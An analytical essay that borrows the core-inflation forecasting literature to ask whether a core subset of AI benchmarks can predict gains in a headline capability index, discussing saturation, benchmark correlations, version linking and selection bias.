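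Core inflation has less of an advantage over headline inflation when headline inflation is averaged over a longer period. The Atlanta Fed's *Should we even read the monthly inflation report?* (2011) describes an experiment by Daniel Thornton, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, who used the past 36 months of either core or headline inflation to predict the next 36 months of headline inflation. The two did about equally well, and 24-month trends gave a similar result. Averaging over time removes much of the same noise as dropping volatile prices. Two studies that Crone and colleagues review also support smoothing. Timothy Cogley found in 2002 that a weighted average of past inflation, with the most weight on recent months, fitted later CPI inflation better than the core, median or trimmed measures. Julie Smith found in 2004 that a similar weighted-average model gave the best out-of-sample forecasts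 between 1982 and 2000.

The Irish study *How Useful is Core Inflation for Forecasting Headline Inflation?* compared core measures with an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. In monthly data, the ARIMA model was the most accurate at short horizons, but a core measure from a time-series model was better at longer ones. Together with the American results, this suggests that core measures are more likely to help forecast inflation around two years ahead than six months ahead.

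Economists agree less on which core measure to use. In *Weighted Median Inflation Around the World*, Ball, Carvalho and colleagues examined 38 economies from 1990 to 2021 and found that the median was more closely related to headline inflation over the next year than the standard core measure was. This result favors the median but doesn't show whether either measure predicts better than past headline inflation. Robert Rich and Charles Steindel found that the best predictor changed with the sample period and the forecast horizon. They concluded in 2007, in a passage quoted in *Tracking Trend Inflation*, that there was no compelling analytical reason to focus on a measure that excludes food and energy.

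Bryan, Cecchetti and Wiggins report one of the strongest results for trimming in *Efficient Inflation Estimation*. They compared measures of inflation with a long-run centered average, which combines months before and after each date. Trimming 9% from each end of the CPI's price changes reduced the error by nearly 23% compared with the ordinary average of those changes. A measure can track the centered average well partly because it resembles past months, so the 23% doesn't show how much trimming would improve a forecast.

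### When a price change lasts

James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Fed, rejected the forecasting argument for core inflation in a 2011 speech. The Capital Spectator's *Is The Core Inflation Concept Rotten?* quotes him calling it "wrongheaded, as well as wrong." The published version, *Measuring Inflation* (Bullard, 2011), also argues that dropping the emphasis on core would reconnect the Federal Reserve with households, who notice petrol and grocery prices more than most other prices.

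In a comment printed with Bryan and Cecchetti's paper, Stephen Zeldes raised the more technical objection that the excluded prices may contain information about future inflation. The paper's argument for the median relies on large price shocks being temporary. Zeldes noted that if a lasting rise in inflation first shows up as a few extreme price changes, removing them would be misleading.

The usual reply is that a price can stay high without continuing to rise. Frederic Mishkin, then a Federal Reserve governor, made this point in a Federal Reserve (2007) speech about energy prices that most commentators expected to stay high. Suppose energy is 9% of the basket and its price rises by 30% in one year, then holds steady. The increase adds 2.7 percentage points to headline inflation that year and nothing the next. A measure that excludes energy misses this permanent increase in the cost of living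 but still gives a better forecast of next year's inflation.

This reply works for a one-time price increase. If energy prices rise by 30% every year, the core measure will be 2.7 points too low every year, before allowing for the change in energy's weight. The reply also fails if higher energy prices raise wages and other prices. Core will then move toward headline, and the reverse regression will show it. A jump on a volatile benchmark poses the same problem, because the new record is permanent, but progress may not continue at that pace.

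### Trimmed means since the pandemic

Money and Banking, a blog that Cecchetti co-writes, reassessed the measures that ignore extremes in 2026, after the post-2020 surge in inflation had severely tested them. It still favors trimming for a timely reading of the trend. Between 1995 and 2024, a three-month average of headline PCE inflation missed the surrounding three-year average by more than 1.5 points, while the usual core measure missed by 0.76 and the trimmed mean by 0.63. As with the 23% figure above, the target includes months on both sides of each date, so these are errors in tracking the trend.

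Trimmed-mean and median inflation misstate the trend when price changes are lopsided. For decades, large price cuts were more common in the PCE than large increases, mainly because many goods were getting cheaper. The Dallas Fed corrected for this by trimming 31% of spending from the top and 24% from the bottom, a rule it fitted to data from 1977 to 2009. When goods prices rose sharply during the pandemic, the correction was in the wrong direction. Money and Banking reports Cleveland Fed estimates that by the end of 2021 the trimmed mean understated trend PCE inflation by about 0.35 percentage points and the median by about 0.15. The shortfall was around one point for the corresponding CPI measures.

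The same problem has returned since the 2025 tariffs raised goods prices again. In May 2026, the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean was 2.4%, against 3.4% for inflation without food and energy, so with b = 1 the two core measures would give forecasts one percentage point apart. Money and Banking observes that trimming works best while the trend is stable and worst when it turns, which is when policymakers most need a forecast. It also criticizes fixed exclusions for assuming that some prices never contain information about the trend and that the rest always do.

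### How far the method carries over to AI

Inflation researchers have far more data than exists for frontier AI models. Bryan and Cecchetti had 311 months of prices for 36 components. Crone and colleagues used 101 months to fit each regression, more than twice the length of the frontier record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. They still couldn't establish whether core inflation improved the forecast at most horizons. They also found that using the data available at the time instead of revised data increased the error of PCE forecasts by only 2% to 8%. Revisions to the ECI could matter more, because they can change every earlier score.

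Price indices also have explicit weights. When Crone and colleagues wrote, the CPI's weights came from surveys of household spending and stayed fixed for two years at a time, so anyone could work out how much energy contributed to headline inflation and subtract it. The ECI's weights are only implicit. Removing a benchmark changes the estimated capability of the models tested on it, which changes the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks.

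The most serious difference is that prices have no ceiling. Rents can rise by 3% a year indefinitely, whereas the gains of a core set shrink as its benchmarks saturate, even if AI progress continues at the same pace. K(t) then falls below G(t), and a forecaster who assumes b = 1 will wrongly predict a slowdown. Converting scores to a capability scale helps only while the best models are still below the flat top of the curve. Another difference is that oil prices often fall after a spike, which pulls headline inflation down toward core or below it, whereas a frontier record can stop rising after a jump but never falls.

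## Which benchmarks move together

A core measure of inflation can improve a forecast because the prices it keeps share a trend with total inflation. A core set of benchmarks needs the same kind of link to the headline measure. One way to describe the link is to split the gain on benchmark i in year t into two parts:

gain(i, t) = λ_i F(t) + u_i(t).

F(t) is progress common to all benchmarks, and λ_i is how strongly benchmark i responds to it. The remainder, u_i(t), is whatever affects that benchmark alone, such as a new training method that suits its puzzles. A core set is useful if its benchmarks respond strongly to F(t), if their u_i(t) are small, and if F(t) carries over from one year to the next. It is less useful if progress has several common components that rise at different times, because a small set may follow the wrong one.

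### Agreement across models

Models that do well on benchmarks in one subject, such as coding, tend to do well in others, such as mathematics. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a residual category, and calculated a rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 15 in one place and 17 in another.) The median correlation with the ECI itself was higher, at 0.90 (range 0.46 to 0.96), but Epoch AI calculates the index from the same scores, so some correlation is guaranteed.

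These correlations are rough because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks each ranked five models at random, their correlation would still reach 0.7 about 12% of the time.

The figures are also higher because they mix models from different years. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and practically every benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test based on long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Those models are close enough in age that benchmarks can rank some of them differently.

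The effect can be large. Take nine invented models, three from each of three years, and two benchmarks on which every model beats all the models of earlier years. Within each year, however, the benchmarks disagree completely, so that the best of the three models on one is the worst on the other. The rank correlation across all nine is

1 − (6 × 24) / (9 × 80) = 0.80,

where 24 is the sum of the squared differences in rank. That is slightly above Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category, yet within any single year the correlation is −1.

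Even without this problem, a correlation between score levels would not show whether two benchmarks gain together, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Suppose the record on a coding test rises by 10, 2, 10 and 2 points in four successive years, while the record on a mathematics test rises by 2, 10, 2 and 10. Both records rise every year, so the rank correlation between their levels is 1. The correlation between their gains is −1, because each test gained most in the years when the other gained least. Someone who saw only the levels would wrongly conclude that either test could stand in for the other.

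Correlations between gains on different AI benchmarks are hard to estimate. A benchmark that lasts one to three years gives at most three separate yearly gains, and gains on two benchmarks can be compared only for periods when both were in use. Measuring gains every six months would give more data points, but they would be noisier.

### More than one component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine the common components directly. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats the process on the variation that remains.

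The largest component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across the twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks. It is therefore close to a plain average and measures how good a model is overall. Another component is only slightly larger than expected in random data of the same shape, and the rest look like noise.

That borderline component has large positive weights on tests in which a model operates software or completes office tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest scores on the component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, which explains the name "Claudiness".

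The analysis probably overstates how much the benchmarks have in common. It pools models from different years, so the general component partly reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using values from similar cases (a nearest-neighbour method), which can make the data look more uniform than they are.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence that benchmarks rise together more because companies work on many domains at once than because of a single underlying ability. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which the model works through a long coding task by itself, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they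 can't tell what counts as unusual.

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities for each model instead of one. The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-back scores much better than a single-ability version. But only 6% of the researchers' table contained scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family usually improves on its predecessor. They also included human test-takers, many of whom find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science very hard, while the reverse is true of many AI models. Some of the evidence for extra axes therefore comes from differences between people and AI models, which don't matter for forecasting an index of AI models.

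The benchmarks that most clearly define the axis for older tests were already close to saturation, and their most recent scores come from models from mid-2024 or earlier. They may have their age in common more than any skill, so benchmarks that move together don't necessarily measure the same skill.

### When developers shift their effort

Differences between companies' models can persist across generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, do better on software-engineering benchmarks than expected from their general ECI. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general scores.

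The frontier record changes hands between companies, as when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra. A change of leader can open or close a gap between a coding-heavy core of benchmarks and the headline measure, even if every company is progressing steadily.

A change in what developers work on would hurt the core set's predictions more. In a hypothetical case, the headline measure is the average of four coding benchmarks and six others, and the core set consists of the four coding benchmarks and one of the others. Developers focus mostly on coding in the first year, then shift to mathematics and science.

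| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on each coding benchmark | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain on each other benchmark | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Headline gain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Core gain | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Overall progress is the same each year. A forecaster who expects the headline gain to move to the core gain (b = 1 in the gap regression) predicts 11 points for year 2 and 7 points for year 3, but the headline gain is 9 points in both years. A forecaster who repeats the last headline gain is right both times.

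The coding benchmarks' steady past gains would not have helped anyone predict this. Their scores might have risen by exactly 12 points a year for several years because companies had steadily worked on coding, and the benchmarks would then have looked ideal for a core set.

The core forecast does better if progress in coding carries over to other subjects. Suppose the gain in year 2 is 12 points on every benchmark. The headline gain is then 12, so the core forecast of 11 is off by one point and the headline forecast of 9 is off by three. Whether a coding-heavy core helps or hurts depends on how far ability transfers between tasks, which Epoch AI's analysis does not settle.

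### Epoch AI's domain indices as ready-made subsets

Forecasters can use Epoch AI's indices for mathematics and software engineering instead of building a subset index from scratch, or they can design their own variant in an online explorer. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI fixes each benchmark's difficulty and slope at their values in the general index. It then re-estimates each model's capability from the scores on the domain's benchmarks alone, using the general index's older method of least squares with a penalty, and rescales the results to the same two reference models.

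If a domain contained only ARC-AGI, with its difficulty of 145.4 and slope of 0.21, a model that scored 80% would have a domain capability of

145.4 + ln(0.80 / 0.20) / 0.21 ≈ 152,

before the penalty and rescaling, whatever its general score. In practice, Epoch AI requires scores on at least two benchmarks in a domain. Two is still very few. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a model's results at random with replacement, and with two benchmarks half of those draws contain only one of them.

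Comparing gains on a domain index with gains on the general index is misleading over long periods, even though the two share a scale. Suppose coding ability is improving twice as fast as everything else. A coding benchmark gets a difficulty of about 145 if typical models score 50% on it when the general index is 145, and about 155 if they reach 50% when the general index is 155. As the general index rises by 10 points, the coding index will therefore also rise by about 10, even though coding ability has improved far more than general ability.

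Epoch AI therefore warns against using the domain indices to compare long-term trends between subjects. The indices can show a one-off jump, or a family of models that moves from below its general score to above it. In the gap regression, K(t) − G(t) can be positive or negative for a while, but the method pushes its long-run average toward zero, so a core index of this kind could show a temporary gap but not a lasting difference in pace.

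Because the difficulties are held fixed, a benchmark left out of the subset still affects the result. Its scores influenced the general fit, which supplied the difficulty and slope of every remaining benchmark. To remove a volatile benchmark's influence entirely, a forecaster would have to re-estimate the difficulties from the core set alone.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is not a core set. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 new ones and fitted them together with the existing benchmarks. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but no general one.

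### Choosing a small subset by search

A forecaster could let a computer search for the most informative benchmarks instead of choosing them by subject. Most attempts come from research on cheaper testing of existing models, but some show how well the selected benchmarks stay informative when better models arrive.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network to predict missing results on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. They had 56,143 results from 51 models on 313 tasks, and the network used the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. It accounted for more than 95% of the variance when they held out results at random. This fell to 86% when they held out whole model families and whole tasks together, which is closer to a new developer's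 situation.

They then looked for a small set of tasks from which the network could best predict a new family's results on all the others. One method drew 5,000 random sets and kept the best. Another grouped similar tasks into clusters and took one from each. Eight tasks chosen by the random search, or 16 simply drawn at random, were as informative as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard, a widely used selection of difficult tasks. Clustering did about as well as the random search or better, which suggests that variety is important.

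BIG-bench Hard consists of tasks selected for their difficulty, and it represented the full BIG-bench collection less well than random draws of tasks did. Predictions from it even ranked a Google model with two billion parameters above GPT-3 Large, which did better on the full collection. Selecting a core set of benchmarks for steadiness could also make it less representative than a random draw.

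The evidence for stronger models is discouraging but incomplete. Ye and colleagues found that the results of larger models were harder to predict. In a separate experiment, they withheld the largest version of GPT-3 or of PaLM, a Google model, and tried to predict its results from those of the other models. The network fitted the training data too closely and predicted the withheld models' results poorly. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the small sets of tasks still worked on later models, and their six model families all date from 2020 to 2022.

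In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judge a selection by its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts performance on tasks outside the selection. They tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method selects individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. After each answer from a model, it picks the question expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions. The average error on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

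Krumdick and colleagues describe this as extrapolation, but only the tasks were new in kind, not the models. They split the models at random, using 55 to fit the method and 10 to test it, so the test models were on average no stronger or more recent than the others. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, but in a small check on one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found no significant loss of accuracy.

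One factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their data, more than in Epoch AI's analysis. Their table has no gaps, which makes the figure more trustworthy in one respect. However, their models range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and a spread that wide inflates agreement between benchmarks, just as a spread of release dates does. They also say that most of their tasks are short and have clear answers, unlike the agentic tests on which Claude models stand out.

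The formula behind adaptive selection suggests why any fixed set becomes outdated. With a single ability, the information that a question provides about a model is

I = α² p(1 − p),

where α is the question's slope and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Information is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25α². At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475α², about a fifth as much. Questions that separate today's models well will therefore say little about much better ones. An adaptive test can switch to harder questions if it has any, but a fixed core set cannot.

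Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) directly tested predictions for stronger models in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. In the easier test, they calibrated the methods on a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In the harder test, they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the best 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points for five of the methods, and the last column gives the result for 200 questions.

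| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Regression with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

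On similar models, a regression on random questions reduced the error considerably, and searching through 10,000 sets of questions reduced it only slightly more. Learning how the answers relate to the full score therefore mattered much more than choosing the questions. On stronger models, relying on that relationship made the estimates worse. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points, about three times that of a plain average, and using four times as many questions barely helped. The methods that were most accurate on similar models became much less accurate than a plain average. This goes further than Ling and colleagues' suggestion that careful selection may lose its advantage on stronger models.

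Only one method still beat the plain average overall. It predicts a model's results on the questions the model hasn't answered, then corrects for the average error of such predictions on the questions it has answered. This correction keeps the estimate from being far off when the earlier models are a poor guide. The method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the improvement averaged only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

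Zhang and colleagues sorted the models in their harder test by score, not by release date. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the methods had 50 answers from each of the stronger models. The same failure could still affect a core set weighted by regression on past models, because future models will usually be stronger. A plain average of the core benchmarks avoids that risk but ignores any evidence from past models about which benchmarks matter most.

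## Whether a fixed set of benchmarks can keep the same scale for years

A fixed core set eventually stops showing progress because its benchmarks saturate. Replacing them makes gains measurable again, but the new set rarely has the same scale as the old one.

### Equal steps in capability, unequal steps in score

The logistic formula behind the ECI shows how much saturation distorts gains. The table uses ARC-AGI's difficulty (145.4) and slope (0.21) and assumes the frontier gains seven ECI points every six months, the pace of the reasoning-model trend.

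| Months | Capability | Expected score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131.4 | 5.0% | – |
| 6 | 138.4 | 18.7% | 13.7 |
| 12 | 145.4 | 50.0% | 31.3 |
| 18 | 152.4 | 81.3% | 31.3 |
| 24 | 159.4 | 95.0% | 13.7 |
| 30 | 166.4 | 98.8% | 3.8 |
| 36 | 173.4 | 99.7% | 0.9 |

Capability rises at a constant rate throughout, but a forecaster who looks only at the scores would see progress speed up in the first year and almost stop in the third. This happens because one extra point of capability adds about αp(1 − p) to the score, where α is the slope and p is the current score. On ARC-AGI, that is 5.3 percentage points when the score is 50%, 1.0 at 95% and 0.2 at 99%.

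Real scores follow the same pattern. Epoch AI lists results alongside an early edition of the index, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 130 points, o1 about 141 and GPT-5 150. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the three models scored 7%, 73% and 87%. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath they scored 1%, 9% and 25%. The two upgrades were about equally large on the index, yet one test shows a sharp slowdown and the other a speed-up. (Both tests feed into the index, so this illustrates the curve and doesn't confirm it.)

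The slope, α, determines how long a benchmark can stay in use. A score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39/α points of capability, which is 21 points on ARC-AGI and 55 on WeirdML. If capability grows by 14 points a year, ARC-AGI would be informative for 18 months and WeirdML for almost four years. By the formula, GPT-4 should score about 18% on WeirdML and Claude Fable 5.2 about 91%, so a fixed core of benchmarks this broad could just about span the whole record of the index. However, benchmarks with shallow curves measure capability less precisely.

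### What converting scores back can repair

Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where D is the benchmark's difficulty. Applied to the scores in the table, this returns steps of exactly seven points, and the false slowdown disappears. A core set should therefore measure gains in converted capability and not in percentage points.

However, the conversion magnifies noise near the top of the scale. On a test of 41 problems with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 20 to 21 correct answers adds 0.5 points of capability. Going from 39 to 40 adds 3.4 points, and the gain from 40 to 41 is infinite.

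Faulty questions cause a problem that better measurement of the same test would not solve. Suppose 5% of the answer key is wrong, so that even a perfect model scores 95%. The last three scores in the table become 90.2%, 93.9% and 94.7%. An analyst who doesn't know about the faults will convert these to capabilities of 156.0, 158.4 and 159.2, which are gains of 2.4 and 0.8 points when the real gains were seven points each time. The slowdown in scores therefore remains after the conversion, and looks like a slowdown in capability gains.

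An analyst who knows a benchmark's true ceiling can correct for it. But once several models have reached that ceiling, no formula can recover the differences between them from their scores. An analyst also can't use a formula to determine whether a score rose because the model improved or because the answers had got into its training data.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified

AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it in 14 months. Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, written mostly by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score at launch was about 5% according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and 6.25% according to a prediction market from the same day, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath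 Tier 4*. The latter figure is three of the 48 private problems that Epoch AI uses for scoring. Epoch AI suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. The test changed over this period. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI multiplied the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write per problem) by ten in November 2025 because models kept exceeding the limit, but it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it fixed the grading of one problem and the wording of another, each worth about two percentage points, and retested the reworded problem only on models that had scored above 10%. Partial reruns save money, but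 they compare new models on a more generous test with old models on a stricter one, which can exaggerate the gain between them.

Larger corrections followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that 12 of the tier's 50 problems had been corrected and seven removed, which left 43, including two public ones. A repost of Epoch AI's announcement, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, says the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Someone who only wants to know which model is best can therefore mostly ignore the revision, but it matters for forecasting because a record that switches to the new version in June 2026 will show a rise that no new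 model caused.

On the corrected set, 量子位 reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98% and calls the tier saturated. A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. In September, Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and according to 量子位 Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated as well. (A problem counts as solved if any model has ever succeeded on it, so Astra could still miss one in a given run.)

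Leaked problems are an obvious possible explanation for scores rising this fast, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. But in the only available check, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those 28 problems, solving 25% of them compared with 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the check used an earlier model and the uncorrected set.

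OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests to check each repair, in February 2026 after finding faults in the tests. Tests that reject correct repairs create the hidden ceiling described above, so a narrow spread among the best models can reflect bad tests as much as real saturation. The benchmark also did poorly when Ho and colleagues used it alone to predict METR's time horizons. The R² was negative, meaning that the predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. The comparison covered a couple of dozen models at most, but it suggests that a benchmark shouldn't be put in the core just because it is well known and widely reported.

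### Linking an old version to a new one

To link two versions of a test, analysts usually take the models that have results on both and regress their new scores on their old ones:

g(new) = a + b g(old) + e,

where g converts the scores to a chosen scale, such as a logarithm, and e is the error. If b = 1, the versions differ only by a constant shift, a, and every gain is the same size on both. If b is not 1, the new version stretches or shrinks gains.

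Removing bad questions is enough to change the slope of new scores against old ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the seven problems removed from Tier 4 had been impossible to answer and the other 43 had been sound. A model that solves half of the sound problems would score 43% on the old set and 50% on the new one, and a model that solves all of them would score 86% and 100%. In plain percentages, the slope is (100 − 50) / (86 − 43) = 1.16, so the revision makes every gain 16% larger.

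METR revised its time horizon measure in January 2026, moving from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. Costa linked the two versions using the base-2 logarithms of the horizons for the seven systems with results on both. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If the horizon doubled every seven months on version 1.0, it would double every 5.8 months on version 1.1 for the same models. A forecaster who used the old version for early years and the new one for later years could mistake this difference for an acceleration.

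Seven systems are enough to cast doubt on a simple shift but too few to measure the stretch precisely. Leaving out any one system gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But the interval from all seven systems allows anything from a 2% stretch, which hardly matters, to a 39% stretch, which would change most conclusions about the pace of progress. Costa calculates that the slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. The preprint's entire record, which is a selection of systems rather than a complete list, contains only 26 with a METR horizon.

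The true slope could be higher or lower than 1.206. It could be higher because ordinary regression treats the old horizons as exact. Independent errors in them pull the slope toward zero, and errors common to both versions (likely if the versions share tasks) pull it toward 1. It could be lower because chance has often exaggerated a result that only just reaches significance in a small sample.

The slope between two benchmarks also depends on the scale used. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.976 on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), but 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. The log-odds slope is consistent with a simple shift, but also with a change of 15% in either direction, since its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23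 systems. Even a precise link would have limited meaning, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning.

Publishers could get better links between versions without testing dozens of models. The precision of the slope depends on both the number of systems and the spread of their old scores, and doubling the spread helps about as much as quadrupling the number of systems. A publisher planning a revision should run old and weak models on the new version along with the latest ones, as long as their scores stay off the flat ends of the curve. This matters most for a programme as dominant as METR's, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, because a change to its suite alters most of the evidence at once.

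### A fixed core or a replaceable one

A fixed core is a good choice for a single forecast made today because nobody can change its benchmarks after seeing the results. But testing whether core gains predict headline gains requires forecasts made at many dates over several years, and by the end of that period a fixed core would consist largely of saturated benchmarks. That test works better with a core whose benchmarks change under a rule the forecaster writes down in advance.

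The gap regression uses the core's gain over the past year, K(t), not its level several years ago. A forecaster can therefore use one set of benchmarks for the year before one origin and a different set for the year before the next, without linking the two sets, provided that all the gains are on the capability scale.

The wording of the rule can still bias the result. Suppose it drops every benchmark whose top score exceeds 90% at the forecast origin. If two equally difficult benchmarks start the year at 50% and end it at 95% and 70%, the rule keeps only the slower one, so the core gain comes out too low. Choosing benchmarks by their scores at the start of the year avoids this bias, but some will then saturate during the year. With ARC-AGI's slope and a frontier that gains 14 points a year, only benchmarks that start below about 32% will still be under 90% at the end. In a year with a 24-point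 gain, like the latest one, any benchmark that steep will reach 90% if it starts above 10%. The core would then need broader benchmarks or a shorter period for measuring gains.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for individual problems. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which models must prove or disprove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Solutions will eventually enter training data, and Epoch AI says it can then leave out problems solved before a model's training ended and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the test harder over time, because the easiest problems tend to be solved first. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in its official run, scoring 3%, and its score would drop to zero if Epoch AI left out those two.

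The new benchmark also shows why a successor has to enter the core early. The other four models that Epoch AI tested on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored zero. Astra scores near the top of Tier 4 and near the bottom of the Erdős set, so neither measures its capability precisely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 the ECI could still separate Astra, at 166, from Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, but the ECI also used other benchmarks. A small core would need a rule for adding a successor while several models still score between 10% and 90% on both the old test and the new one.

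Revisions in the middle of a year, like the one to Tier 4 in June 2026, need a separate rule. The safest is to rerun the leading models from the start of the year on the corrected version, so that the starting and ending scores come from the same test. If developers have withdrawn those models, the old and new versions can only be connected by a statistical link, whose error can be as large as the difference being measured. With a link as uncertain as Costa's, a converted gain of 14 points could be anything from about 12 to 16. That range is about as wide as the whole gap between core and headline in the invented index of ten benchmarks, which was four points.

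## What in-sample fits and out-of-sample tests show

Once gains are on a common scale, a forecaster can check whether a core set of benchmarks would have predicted past rises in the headline measure. The result can easily mislead, because a core set that is useless for predicting future gains can still fit past ones very well.

### How a useless core set can look good

Frontier records never fall, so any two that keep rising will be highly correlated over a few years. On 9 November of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, the ECI record stood at about 126, 136, 150 and 174. A straight line fitted against the calendar year accounts for 96% of the variation in those values. But nobody in November 2025 could have used the calendar year to predict that the next year's gain would be 24 points rather than 14.

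Comparing gains instead of levels removes most of this problem. Some remains because the gains also grew, from 10 to 14 to 24, so a core set whose gains happened to grow over the same years would seem to predict them. The gap regression goes further and predicts the change in the gain.

Overlap also creates a correlation, since the core set is part of the headline measure. If the gains of the ten benchmarks in the invented index vary independently and by the same amount, the average gain of the six core benchmarks will still account for 60% of the variation in the average gain of all ten over the same period. Overlap can have a similar effect in a forecast. If the core benchmarks repeat last year's gains, those gains predict the core's share of next year's headline gain, whatever the other four benchmarks do.

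That helps someone who only wants to predict the published index, but it doesn't show that the core set follows a trend common to all the benchmarks, which was the reason for choosing it. A forecaster can test for such a trend by recomputing the headline measure without the core benchmarks and checking whether the core gain still predicts it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) similarly removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the predictor benchmarks when they predicted scores on arithmetic tasks.

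A forecaster can also choose the subset after seeing what happened. If a worthless core set has an even chance of beating the headline forecast in any one year, it has a one-in-eight chance of doing so three years in a row. On average, about 26 of the 210 possible six-benchmark sets would then beat the headline forecast in all three years. Choosing the core set by a written rule that uses only information from before the forecast origin prevents this.

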